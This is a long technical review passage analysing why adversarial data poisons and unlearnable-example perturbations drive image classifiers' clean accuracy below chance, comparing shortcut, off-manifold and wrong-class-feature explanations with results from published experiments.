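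The class-targeted adversarial poisons gave 7.96% accuracy on clean images, almost seven standard errors below the 10% expected by chance. None of the other ten poisons scored under 10%. In this set-up, Yu and colleagues' synthetic perturbations gave 25.75% and error-minimising noise gave 24.56%. These higher accuracies also fit the shortcut explanation, since a victim that still learns something from the photographs should do better than chance.

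Models trained on shortcut perturbations also make different errors from those in Fowl and colleagues' heatmaps, where models mistake clean images of the attack's target class for the class that was perturbed toward it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes a poison designed as a shortcut. The method fits a linear model to clean images, finds a perturbation from which that model would predict the correct label, and subtracts the perturbation from the image. Models trained on the result gave uncertain predictions for clean test images of every class, and their predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "car", "bird" and "truck".

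To test whether the victim had learned to recognise the perturbations, the same paper applied perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. A picture of a ship, for example, might get a perturbation made for a frog. The victim predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, so it had learned to classify images almost entirely by their perturbations.

These perturbations come from a linear model trained on clean images, so they aren't wholly arbitrary. Subtracting that model's evidence for "dog" from photographs labelled "dog" could teach a network that weak evidence means "dog". The network would then tend not to label clean photographs of dogs as "dog". This may explain why two settings of the method gave accuracies of 7.20% and 7.64%. Both settings put more weight than usual on removing the linear model's evidence from the photograph, and both trained the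 victims without random crops and flips. The paper doesn't report which errors these victims made, so this explanation is a guess.

### Low scores from unequal classes and partial poisoning

Shortcuts have also produced scores below 10% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Three networks trained with Yu and colleagues' synthetic perturbations scored between 7.8% and 9.7%, but a fourth, VGG-11, scored 18.1%. Huang and colleagues used error-minimising noise and measured 8.22% for ResNet-18 and 7.66% for ResNet-50.

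These scores don't require systematic errors, because the digits in SVHN are not equally common. If digit k makes up a share pₖ of the test images and a classifier answers k with probability qₖ regardless of the image, its expected accuracy is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_Kp_K,

which can lie anywhere between the smallest share and the largest. In the SVHN test set the digit 9 accounts for about 6% of the images and the digit 1 for about 20%. A network that has learned nothing about digits and nearly always gives one of the rarer answers would therefore score around 6% to 8%. Neither paper shows which digits its networks answered, so this is not confirmed. But on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal, the same synthetic perturbations left all four networks above 10%.

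Scores also fall very low when only some classes are poisoned. Yu and colleagues added their synthetic perturbations to one, three or five CIFAR-10 classes and left the rest clean. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy, in percent, on clean test images.

| Number of poisoned classes | Synthetic, clean classes | Synthetic, poisoned classes | Error-minimising, clean classes | Error-minimising, poisoned classes |
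|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 2.7 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 0.6 | 93.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 93.2 | 2.9 | 93.8 | 3.1 |

If only the bird photographs are poisoned, the network learns to predict "bird" from the perturbation and the other nine classes from what they look like. A clean bird photograph lacks the perturbation, and its shape and background partly match aeroplanes or frogs, so the network almost always chooses one of the nine clean classes. Accuracy on birds therefore falls far below 10%, even though no bird features appeared under another label in the training data.

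As this account predicts, the errors run in one direction. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the birds, the network put clean birds into other classes but didn't call other animals birds. But the account can't explain a score below chance when all ten classes are poisoned, because the network then relies on perturbations to identify every class, and there is no clean class for it to put unperturbed images into.

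### Useful features in the victims

If adversarial poisons worked only as an arbitrary code, a model trained on them should have learned little about natural images. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze every layer of a trained model except the last, which combines the other layers' features into an answer. They then retrained the last layer on 5,000 clean images. High accuracy after retraining means the frozen layers compute features that are useful on clean images, even if the model had linked them to the wrong labels.

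They did the same with an untrained ResNet-18, whose random features gave 35.97%. They also measured how well a linear model could fit each poison, and whether removing the pattern the model learned restored clean accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the best result over all epochs in the last column.

| Training set | Linear fit to perturbations alone | Linear fit to perturbed images | Victim's clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after removing the linear pattern | Clean accuracy after retraining the last layer |
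|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | | 53.94 | 94.37 | 90.16 | |
| Class-targeted adversarial | 100 | 62.40 | 7.96 | 14.74 | 69.99 |
| Noise shared by each class | 100 | 100 | 10.03 | 90.37 | 66.79 |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 25.75 | 87.99 | 43.31 |
| Error-minimising, per image | 100 | 100 | 24.56 | 65.17 | 39.56 |
| Autoregressive | 39.58 | 53.97 | 13.77 | 13.03 | 58.73 |

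The adversarial victim reached 69.99%, about 34 points more than the untrained network. Three other architectures trained on the same poisons reached 64.73% to 71.70%. On SVHN, a victim of adversarial poisoning reached 87.06% after retraining, compared with 32.05% for an untrained network.

Class-shared noise did almost as well in the last column, but its best result came from an early epoch. The network's features got worse after that, presumably because it replaced them with detectors for the noise. With adversarial poisons, the features kept improving even as the victim's clean accuracy fell below chance, and the final victim still reached nearly 70% after retraining. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think this happens because the perturbations correspond to features that networks really use, so retraining only has to connect those features to the right classes.

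But retraining the last layer doesn't show where in the training images the features came from. The victim may have learned some of them from the visible dogs and cats, even if it doesn't use those features to choose its answers. The result is therefore strong evidence that the victim learns more than a meaningless code, but weaker evidence that what it learned came from the perturbations.

### Removing the linear pattern

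The projection experiment in the table removes the part of each poisoned image that a linear model finds most useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to the perturbed images, which gives one list of 3,072 weights per class. They computed ten perpendicular directions that span these lists, put them in a matrix Q, and replaced each image x with

x − QQᵀx.

Deleting the part of each image that lies along the ten directions, while leaving the other 3,062 dimensions unchanged, almost completely repaired the datasets with class-shared noise and synthetic perturbations, as expected if a simple linear code caused the harm. On adversarial poisons, it raised clean accuracy only from 7.96% to 14.74%.

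The harmful part of an adversarial perturbation could still be linear despite this failure. The linear model was fitted to whole images, it fitted only 62.40% of the adversarial set, and its weights resembled those learned from clean photographs. A better test would fit a linear model to the perturbations alone, remove its ten directions from the images, and train a new classifier on the result. If accuracy recovered, a linear pattern would be responsible, though that pattern could still consist of features of the wrong class.

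Autoregressive perturbations show that a poison doesn't need a linear pattern. They are synthetic textures in which a fixed rule computes each value from neighbouring ones. A linear model fits only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fits of clean images, yet they reduced accuracy on clean images to 13.77%. A small two-layer convolutional network can tell the classes apart, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable". Autoregressive textures are still shortcuts, but this result corrects Yu and colleagues' account of which shortcuts work.

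### Newer comparisons with other poisons

In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) compared how different poisons affect training. For each layer, they searched for the small parameter change that altered the training loss most. They counted a layer's parameters as "learnable" if the loss changed by more than a threshold taken from clean training. Their "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters in the poisoned network divided by the number in a network trained on clean images.

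On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 1.639 for class-targeted adversarial poisons and between 0.157 and 0.464 for five other poisons, including 0.343 for Yu and colleagues' synthetic perturbations. Ye and colleagues interpret the high value as a sign that a model trained on the class-targeted poisons keeps learning erroneous features, whereas models trained on the others soon stop learning. They also write that shortcuts are only one of the factors that make such data unlearnable.

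The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't hold everywhere. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ratio was 2.269 for adversarial poisons and 1.796 for synthetic ones. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it was 0.584 for adversarial poisons, lower than the 1.573 for error-minimising noise. The measure also reflects how strongly the loss depends on the parameters, not which features the network has learned. The ResNet-18 trained on adversarial poisons had 29.85% clean accuracy, which is above chance.

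*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* argues instead that adversarial poisons and shortcuts both work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. The evidence is indirect. A more linear network should be easier to fool with the fast gradient sign method, so the paper measures how much accuracy networks lose under that attack. With the attack limited to changes of 1/255 per pixel, networks trained on an equal mix of poisoned and clean images lost more accuracy than networks trained on the clean half alone. The additional loss was 25.44 points for adversarial poisons, 14.26 for synthetic perturbations and 25.15 for autoregressive ones.

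However, a network can also become easier to fool by relying more on non-robust features, rather than by becoming linear, and the wrong-class-feature explanation predicts such reliance for adversarial poisons. Autoregressive perturbations have a large effect even though a linear model can't separate them, which is another reason to doubt that the measure tracks linearity closely.

### Shortcuts and wrong-class features together

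Part of the disagreement is about what "shortcut" means. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data unlearnable, uses the term only for patterns made without gradients, which excludes adversarial perturbations by definition. Yu and colleagues use it more broadly, to include features of the wrong class. The substantive question is therefore whether the pattern occurs in clean images of another class.

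Predicting the label and containing class features are separate properties of a perturbation, and the experiments cover most of the combinations. Random noise drawn for each image has neither property, and the model Fowl and colleagues trained on it still scored 90.52% on clean images. Noise shared by a class predicts the label without containing class features, and accuracy falls to 10.03%. Class-targeted adversarial perturbations have both properties, and accuracy falls to 7.96%. The model then tends to label clean images of a target class as the class whose training images were perturbed toward it.

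Class features that don't predict the label are harder to study. Wang and colleagues came close to testing them by choosing a random target class for each image. This had little effect, but they worked with adversarially trained networks and a larger perturbation budget. Fowl and colleagues' weak untargeted result on ImageNet also suggests that such features do little on their own. It seems likely that a perturbation has to predict the label to cause a collapse in accuracy, and that its class content then determines which mistakes the victim makes on clean images.

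The two-point difference between 10.03% and 7.96% doesn't measure how much the class content matters, because victim models with similar accuracies can be systematically misled on very different shares of the test set.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that unlearnable examples lose their effect when the victim starts from a pretrained network whose early layers stay fixed. Those layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images and filter out much of the perturbation, so a label code works only if the victim can learn to detect it. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) countered this resistance by deliberately tying perturbations to wrong classes. Choosing classes easily confused with the correct one produced the basic effect, and adding random and very dissimilar classes strengthened it. The results don't show whether these perturbations contain natural features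 of the wrong classes, but they suggest that choosing a wrong class can help a perturbation compete with features the victim has already learned.

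## Measurements of whether adversarial images leave the natural-image manifold

The off-manifold explanation comes from research into why a network trained on clean images fails on slightly altered ones, which is a different question from the one in this report. According to the geometric theories in that literature, a departure from natural images causes errors only if it is in a direction to which the network is sensitive.

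### How a class boundary can pass close to every image

Natural images are like a thin horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with dog photographs in one patch and cat photographs in another. Every point off the sheet is an array of pixel values that no camera would produce. A classifier assigns a class to every point in the room, but all its training images lie on the sheet. The boundary between its dog and cat regions has to cross the sheet between the two patches, but it can run anywhere above and below the sheet, including just over the dog photographs.

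Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to high codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off the data manifold. A flat sheet in a room has a codimension of one. If the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, their codimension is more than 3,000. To resist perturbations of length ε, a network must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold, and training only on points from the manifold doesn't ensure this. In experiments with two concentric circles, networks became steadily easier to fool as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions that the data didn't use.

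*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes how the boundary could come so close to the data. Suppose the boundary starts as a vertical wall between the dogs and the cats. Tilting the wall about the line where it meets the sheet leaves every image on the sheet in the same class, but a nearly flat wall passes just above one class and just below the other. The paper's mathematics covers linear classifiers and allows the sheet a little thickness. If the images have a variance of 1 along the sheet and a millionth of that perpendicular to it, tilting the wall from 9 to 81 degrees away from the vertical changes the class of only 0.2% of them. By the same formulas, the tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the images.

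*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) replaces the flat boundary with one that bends. In their theory, the boundary first moves close to the whole sheet early in training, then develops shallow dimples that take it slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction. An attack only has to push a cat image down through the nearby boundary, which takes far less movement than travelling along the sheet to the dogs. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as the theory predicts.

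Salvatore and colleagues proposed another reason in 2026. They found that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images in that class, which has roughly 20. The larger set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. The set for "cat" also includes images of pure noise, so a perturbation could move a dog photograph into it without adding anything cat-like.

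### Three meanings of "off the manifold"

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural photographs, and *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) calls it incredibly hard to decide whether a natural image is on or off it. Researchers have measured several different quantities instead:

- **Distance** from the altered image to the nearest natural image, which they find by searching a model of natural images.
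- **Probability** of the altered image under a generative model, a network trained to imitate natural images. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that adversarial examples mostly have low probability, whatever the attack and whichever network it targets.
- **Perpendicular share**, the part of the perturbation at right angles to the manifold at the original image.

Distance from the natural-image manifold and probability under a generative model can give different results. A photograph of a dog in a diving helmet is a natural image, so its distance is zero, but a generative model may give it a low probability.

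### Distances when the manifold is known

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided part of the difficulty by building a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces to make 28-by-28-pixel images. A letter, a typeface and six numbers for the transformation determine each image. They also used three ordinary datasets, EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the networks classified as male or female).

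They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and it stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed. For each adversarial FONTS image, they then searched for the closest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance from the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through the test image and 50 neighbouring images, and the perturbations were again almost perpendicular to it.

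Random noise would have given nearly the same result. The FONTS search kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied only the six transformation numbers. By the dimension count used earlier, a random step in 784 dimensions would end about 99.6% of its length away from a flat six-dimensional surface. With 50 directions, the figure is 97%. The measurements therefore show that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more directly than noise does. Because the letter was fixed, a perturbation that made an A look slightly like a B would also have counted as a departure from the manifold.

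Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold at right angles. A well-trained network has a loss near zero on natural images close to the original. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves it. The argument applies only on the manifold, so it doesn't show where the later steps of a 250-step attack lead.

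### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

A network can also make mistakes on slightly altered images that are still natural. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that the dataset covered the spheres sparsely, so the networks had not learned to classify the whole manifold.

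Stutz and colleagues looked for such examples in more realistic images. For each class they trained a VAE-GAN, which compresses an image into a code of ten numbers and rebuilds the image from it, while a second network penalises unrealistic results. They then changed each number in the code by at most 0.3, instead of changing the pixels directly, until the classifier mislabelled the rebuilt image. Training each VAE-GAN on only one class was meant to keep these changes from altering the image's true class.

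The resulting changes looked meaningful, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. These on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They became rarer as Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images and test error fell, whereas ordinary attacks on FONTS succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors. The quality of the VAE-GANs limits this evidence, since some of the rebuilt letters were irregular and most of the altered CelebA faces looked unrealistic.

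A more recent attack, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), similarly changes the latent code of a pretrained autoencoder from a diffusion model. Its perturbations are smooth and coherent, and they transfer strongly to other networks, so a perturbation doesn't have to look like noise to transfer. Adversarial poisons also work on networks other than the one that produced them.

### How much of a perturbation is perpendicular

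Shamir and colleagues trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and reconstructs the image from them. Changing each number slightly moves the reconstructed image in one direction, and together these directions define a flat surface that approximates the manifold near that image. This let them split each PGD perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran PGD with every step kept on the surface, and again with every step perpendicular to it.

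| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Whole length divided by on-manifold length, expected for a random step | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| The same ratio, measured for adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
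| Length needed by an on-manifold attack, relative to a free one | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Length needed by a perpendicular attack, relative to a free one | 103% | 101% | 102% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations restricted to the manifold had to be six times as long as unrestricted ones, while those restricted to directions perpendicular to it had to be only 1% longer. Most of this difference arises because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the image space, so even a random step is mostly perpendicular to it. CIFAR-10 perturbations are only slightly more perpendicular than random steps. ImageNet perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than random steps, and MNIST perturbations are much less so.

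The last three rows add little information beyond the measured ratio. If the network's scores change linearly over such short distances and the perturbation follows their gradient, then for a ratio of R, the on-manifold part should produce 1/R² of the effect, and an on-manifold attack should need R times the usual length. For CIFAR-10, this gives 3% of the effect and 559% of the length, close to the measured 4% and 623%. Keeping the attack within 128 randomly chosen directions would require about 489% of the usual length.

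Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments on circles provide better evidence. With a codimension of 1, 88% of the perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of the perpendicular to the circles, compared with the 11% expected for random directions. With a codimension of 500, 93% did, but so would nearly all random directions.

Comparing networks on the same images also removes the effect of counting dimensions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training brings adversarial examples closer to their projections on the manifold, and that training with a stronger attack brings them closer still, so the angle depends at least partly on the network. The paper conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, which would fit Srinivas and Bordt's result on gradients.

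### How much depends on the approximate manifold

The autoencoder's errors are larger than the perturbations it helps to measure. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while their free attack moved images by only about 0.30. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would imply a distance of about 0.55 if averaged over pixel values, but even that is larger than 0.30. They therefore had to assume that the surface has the same orientation at the real image as at its reconstruction.

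Autoencoders also compress images mainly by dropping fine detail, as Shamir and colleagues point out. If cats have a characteristic fine texture, the autoencoder may drop it, and a perturbation that adds that texture to another animal would count as off-manifold. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on aeroplanes and cars, so it may also have missed features of the other eight classes.

The manifold's number of dimensions is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues used 16 for MNIST and thought their method might overestimate the number. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a newer method that gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. With 152 dimensions, the on-manifold part of a random step would be about 44% of the step's length, compared with 14% for 16 dimensions.

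### Measurements with diffusion models

Diffusion models can be used to measure an image's displacement from the manifold without relying on an autoencoder's surface. They estimate the score, a vector pointing in the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. *TCFG* (2025) explains that very close to natural images, this vector is perpendicular to the manifold. In the simplest case, where the manifold is flat and blurred by noise of standard deviation σ, an image at distance h from the manifold has a score of length h/σ² that points straight back to it.

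*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports larger score norms for adversarial images than for clean ones, and larger norms for stronger perturbations. The paper takes this as a sign that adversarial images lie far from the regions where natural images are common, and uses the norm to decide how much noise to add when purifying each image. By the formula, though, any step perpendicular to the manifold increases the norm, even if the step is random noise. The result therefore supports the claim that adversarial images are off the manifold, but doesn't show that this distinguishes them from other perturbed images.

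Another approach estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a given image. According to *GradID* (2025), earlier studies often found that this number is higher around adversarial examples. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) lists detecting adversarial examples as one use of such estimates from diffusion models. However, the original proof for the estimator it studies assumed flat manifolds.

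The direction of the perturbation is more informative about the collapse than its distance or the local dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a method that estimates the local dimension by adding a little noise to an image many times, collecting the scores, and counting the independent directions they span. The same scores could be used to split each perturbation in a poisoned set into on-manifold and perpendicular parts.

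### From displacement to errors below chance

Even if adversarial perturbations leave the manifold perpendicularly, this only explains why a network trained on the manifold fails off it. Fowl and colleagues cite Khoury and Hadfield-Menell and Stutz and colleagues for the popular belief about off-manifold images, and both papers mainly concern that kind of failure. In adversarial poisoning, the training images are off the manifold and the test images are on it. The distance between training and test images is the same in both cases, but an argument about the first doesn't automatically apply to the second.

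An ordinary attack searches for the direction that most harms a particular network. Thousands of directions lead off the manifold, so it usually finds one in which the decision boundary is close. The step from a poisoned image back to its clean original is different, because the attack fixed that step before the victim network was trained. It could easily be harmless to that network, as most random steps are. It does harm only if the network became sensitive to that direction during training, for example because the perturbations predicted the label.

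Displacement also does not remove information about the class. Suppose natural images lie on a flat sheet and every training image moves a distance ε perpendicular to it. A clean test image at distance r from an original training image is then at distance √(r² + ε²) from the displaced copy. The same training image is still the closest, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies that image's label, would be as accurate as before.

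However, the dimpled manifold model can produce a score below chance. Suppose the crafting model's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the dogs, with the cat region above the boundary. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and dogs up by 2ε. Shamir and colleagues use this picture to explain why networks learn from relabelled adversarial examples. They argue that with the labels swapped, a new network's boundary settles ε above the displaced cats and ε below the displaced dogs. That is almost the original boundary, so the network classifies clean images correctly.

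Restoring the correct labels changes only the class names, so by the renaming rule the boundary stays where it is and its two sides swap names. Clean cats lie above the boundary, so the classifier now labels them "dog". It labels clean dogs "cat", and accuracy falls towards zero, even though clean cats and dogs are at the same height.

But the same geometry allows accuracy far below chance, at chance or far above it, depending on the dimples in the boundary the victim learns. The displaced cats are all below the original sheet and the displaced dogs are all above it, so a flat boundary along the sheet would also separate them. Clean images would then lie on the boundary, and the victim would classify them at chance. If the dimples were much deeper, so that the boundary passed below the displaced cats and above the displaced dogs, clean images would be on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues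 expect deeper dimples in adversarial training, when a network trains only on adversarial images with correct labels.

The explanation of relabelling also fails for Nakkiran's perturbations that fool only one network. They cross that network's boundary, so a new network trained on them with the target labels should recover the boundary, but it doesn't. Shamir and colleagues name the transfer of perturbations between networks as their main open problem. With ten classes, the model can explain why victims mistake clean frogs for cats in particular only if there are directions off the sheet that correspond to the same class for photographs of different animals.

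### Perturbations that are off the manifold and carry class features

The off-manifold and wrong-class-feature explanations can both be true, because a direction off the manifold can carry information about the class. Tanay and Griffin's tilting requires only that natural images vary little along the tilt direction. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) likewise distinguishes on-manifold from off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, rather than by how useful they are for classification.

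Suppose clean cats average +0.1 on some measure of fine texture, clean dogs average −0.1, and no natural image falls outside ±0.3. An attack adds 1 to every dog and subtracts 1 from every cat. The perturbed dogs now average +0.9, three times the natural maximum, so they are well off the manifold. They have also moved in the direction that indicates a cat. A classifier trained on these images with correct labels learns that positive values mean "dog", so it tends to call clean cats dogs.

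In the first case, accuracy falls below chance because clean cats and clean dogs differ slightly on this measure. If both averaged zero, the same attack would move the images equally far, but the victim's rule would be only a shortcut.

Shamir and colleagues regard their model as complementary to the feature-based account and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features, whereas Nakkiran places the class features along the manifold. On CIFAR-10, about 97% of the squared length of Shamir and colleagues' perturbations was off their approximate manifold. That part could contain most of the non-robust features under their view, but the features would be in the remaining 3% under Nakkiran's. In the examples Shamir and colleagues show, the on-manifold part does resemble the target class. For instance, when the attack changes an aeroplane's classification to ship, this part colours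 the runway blue like the sea.

To find which part of the poisons causes the reversed errors, one could train one set of victims on only the on-manifold parts and another on only the perpendicular parts. The two parts would need to be scaled to the same length, because the perpendicular part is about five times as long and could do more harm for that reason alone.

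## Studies of what adversarial perturbations contain

The wrong-class-feature explanation holds only if the harmful part of a perturbation matches something in clean images of the other class, whether that part lies on or off the manifold. Researchers have looked for a match by testing whether other networks, models trained by other methods, and people respond to the same patterns.

### Transfer between architectures

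Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with different parameters and a different design. The two networks have mainly their training data in common. If a pattern leads both to classify an image as a cat, they probably both learned from clean photographs that the pattern goes with cats.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on five architectures. They trained each architecture on their fixed-target set, labeled with the target classes, and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also trained ordinary classifiers with the same architectures and counted how often adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often.

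The result held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network predicted the target class. This stricter count matters because weaker dog features alone could make a network misclassify a perturbed dog. If the network predicts "cat" in particular, the perturbation must resemble a cat in some way that the network learned from clean images.

Under the renaming rule, models trained on the poisoned data should therefore make more of the reversed mistakes if their architecture is easier to fool. However, the evidence is a correlation across five architectures and one crafting model, ResNet-50, and similar architectures might share its quirks as well as its features.

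### Learners that don't use class labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help networks trained in different ways, not just supervised classifiers. To test this, they built a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each training image, they recorded the numbers that a standard network computes just before its final layer. They perturbed another randomly chosen image until the network computed similar numbers for it, keeping the perturbation's length to at most 0.5, and gave it the first image's label. A picture of a ship could therefore have the label "cat", with only the perturbation linking it to that label. They also built a robust version, using an adversarially trained network and setting no limit on the perturbation.

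They trained networks on these sets in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to describe two altered copies of the same picture similarly.
- Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned and tested it on clean images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on ordinary images.

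| Data and training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that a network learns to associate with a class. But supervised networks trained on the non-robust version classified clean images fairly well, so the features, unlike a backdoor mark, must occur in clean photographs of the right class. The wrong-class-feature explanation depends only on their occurring there.

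The low scores may also have a simpler cause. Contrastive training does little to make a model encode a faint perturbation, so the model represents a perturbed image of a ship as a ship. The linear classifier, which was also trained on the constructed images, then had to learn to assign the label "cat" to representations of ships. Its failure shows that models trained with the other methods mostly don't encode these patterns, but it doesn't show that clean images of cats lack them.

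Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture is the same. This separation is only partial. Attacks using the full contrastive objective lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while attacks using a simplified objective, which just pushes the network's description of the image away from the original, lowered it to 33.20%.

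The patterns only need to be shared among supervised networks for clean accuracy to collapse, because the crafting model and the victim are both supervised classifiers. If Li and colleagues are right, the same poisons should do much less harm to a classifier built on features from contrastive learning.

### Which perturbations use features of the data

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses transfer to sort individual perturbations. Besides the network under attack, the paper trains four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting points. It averages their output probabilities into one list, f̃(x), and calculates

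JSΔ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x + δ) ) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical lists of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the lists for two clean images, one from the original class and one from the target class. If an attack makes the attacked network classify a dog as a cat, a score of 1 means that the other four networks' probabilities change as much as they differ, on average, between a clean dog image and a clean cat image. A score near zero means that their probabilities barely change, and the paper calls such cases adversarial bugs.

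The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 test images with a score below 0.10. All attacks used 100 targeted PGD steps against a ResNet-50. Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters that keep the loss low when the parameters change slightly.

| Perturbation budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | |
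| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5 |

With standard training, most attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, meaning that they have little effect on networks other than the one attacked. Almost no attacks are bugs at 8/255, the budget of Fowl and colleagues' poisons, so bugs are unlikely to be the main content of those poisons. Sharpness-aware training greatly reduces the share of bugs at small budgets. However, an attack that follows only the other four networks' gradients needs an average budget of about 3/255 to fool the network trained this way, the same as for standard training. Vulnerability to bugs and vulnerability to attacks computed on other networks therefore seem to have different causes.

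The last column helps explain why Fowl and colleagues' poisons did little harm when crafted with an adversarially trained model. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of the attacked images correctly, and more than a third of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks.

The score measures transfer. The link to features of the data is an inference, which the paper's repeat of Nakkiran's experiment supports. Networks trained on perturbations designed not to transfer reached 7.8% clean accuracy with fixed targets and 11.3% with random targets. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 33.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

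A score above 0.10 is also a weaker result than fooling another network. Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations at 8/255 fooled a new network only about half the time. The score doesn't distinguish adding cat features from removing dog features, since both change the other networks' outputs.

### How interference can make a small change effective

Transfer doesn't explain why such small changes can have large effects. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks become easier to attack as they store more features per dimension, but made only cautious claims about how much superposition explains in practice.

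A layer of a network describes an image with a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so evidence for one feature also changes the scores of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the score of feature j as

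aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the amount of feature i in the image and vᵢ is its direction, with length one. The sum is the interference. It is usually small for natural images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can choose the combination.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features in these directions:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), frog = (0.71, −0.71).

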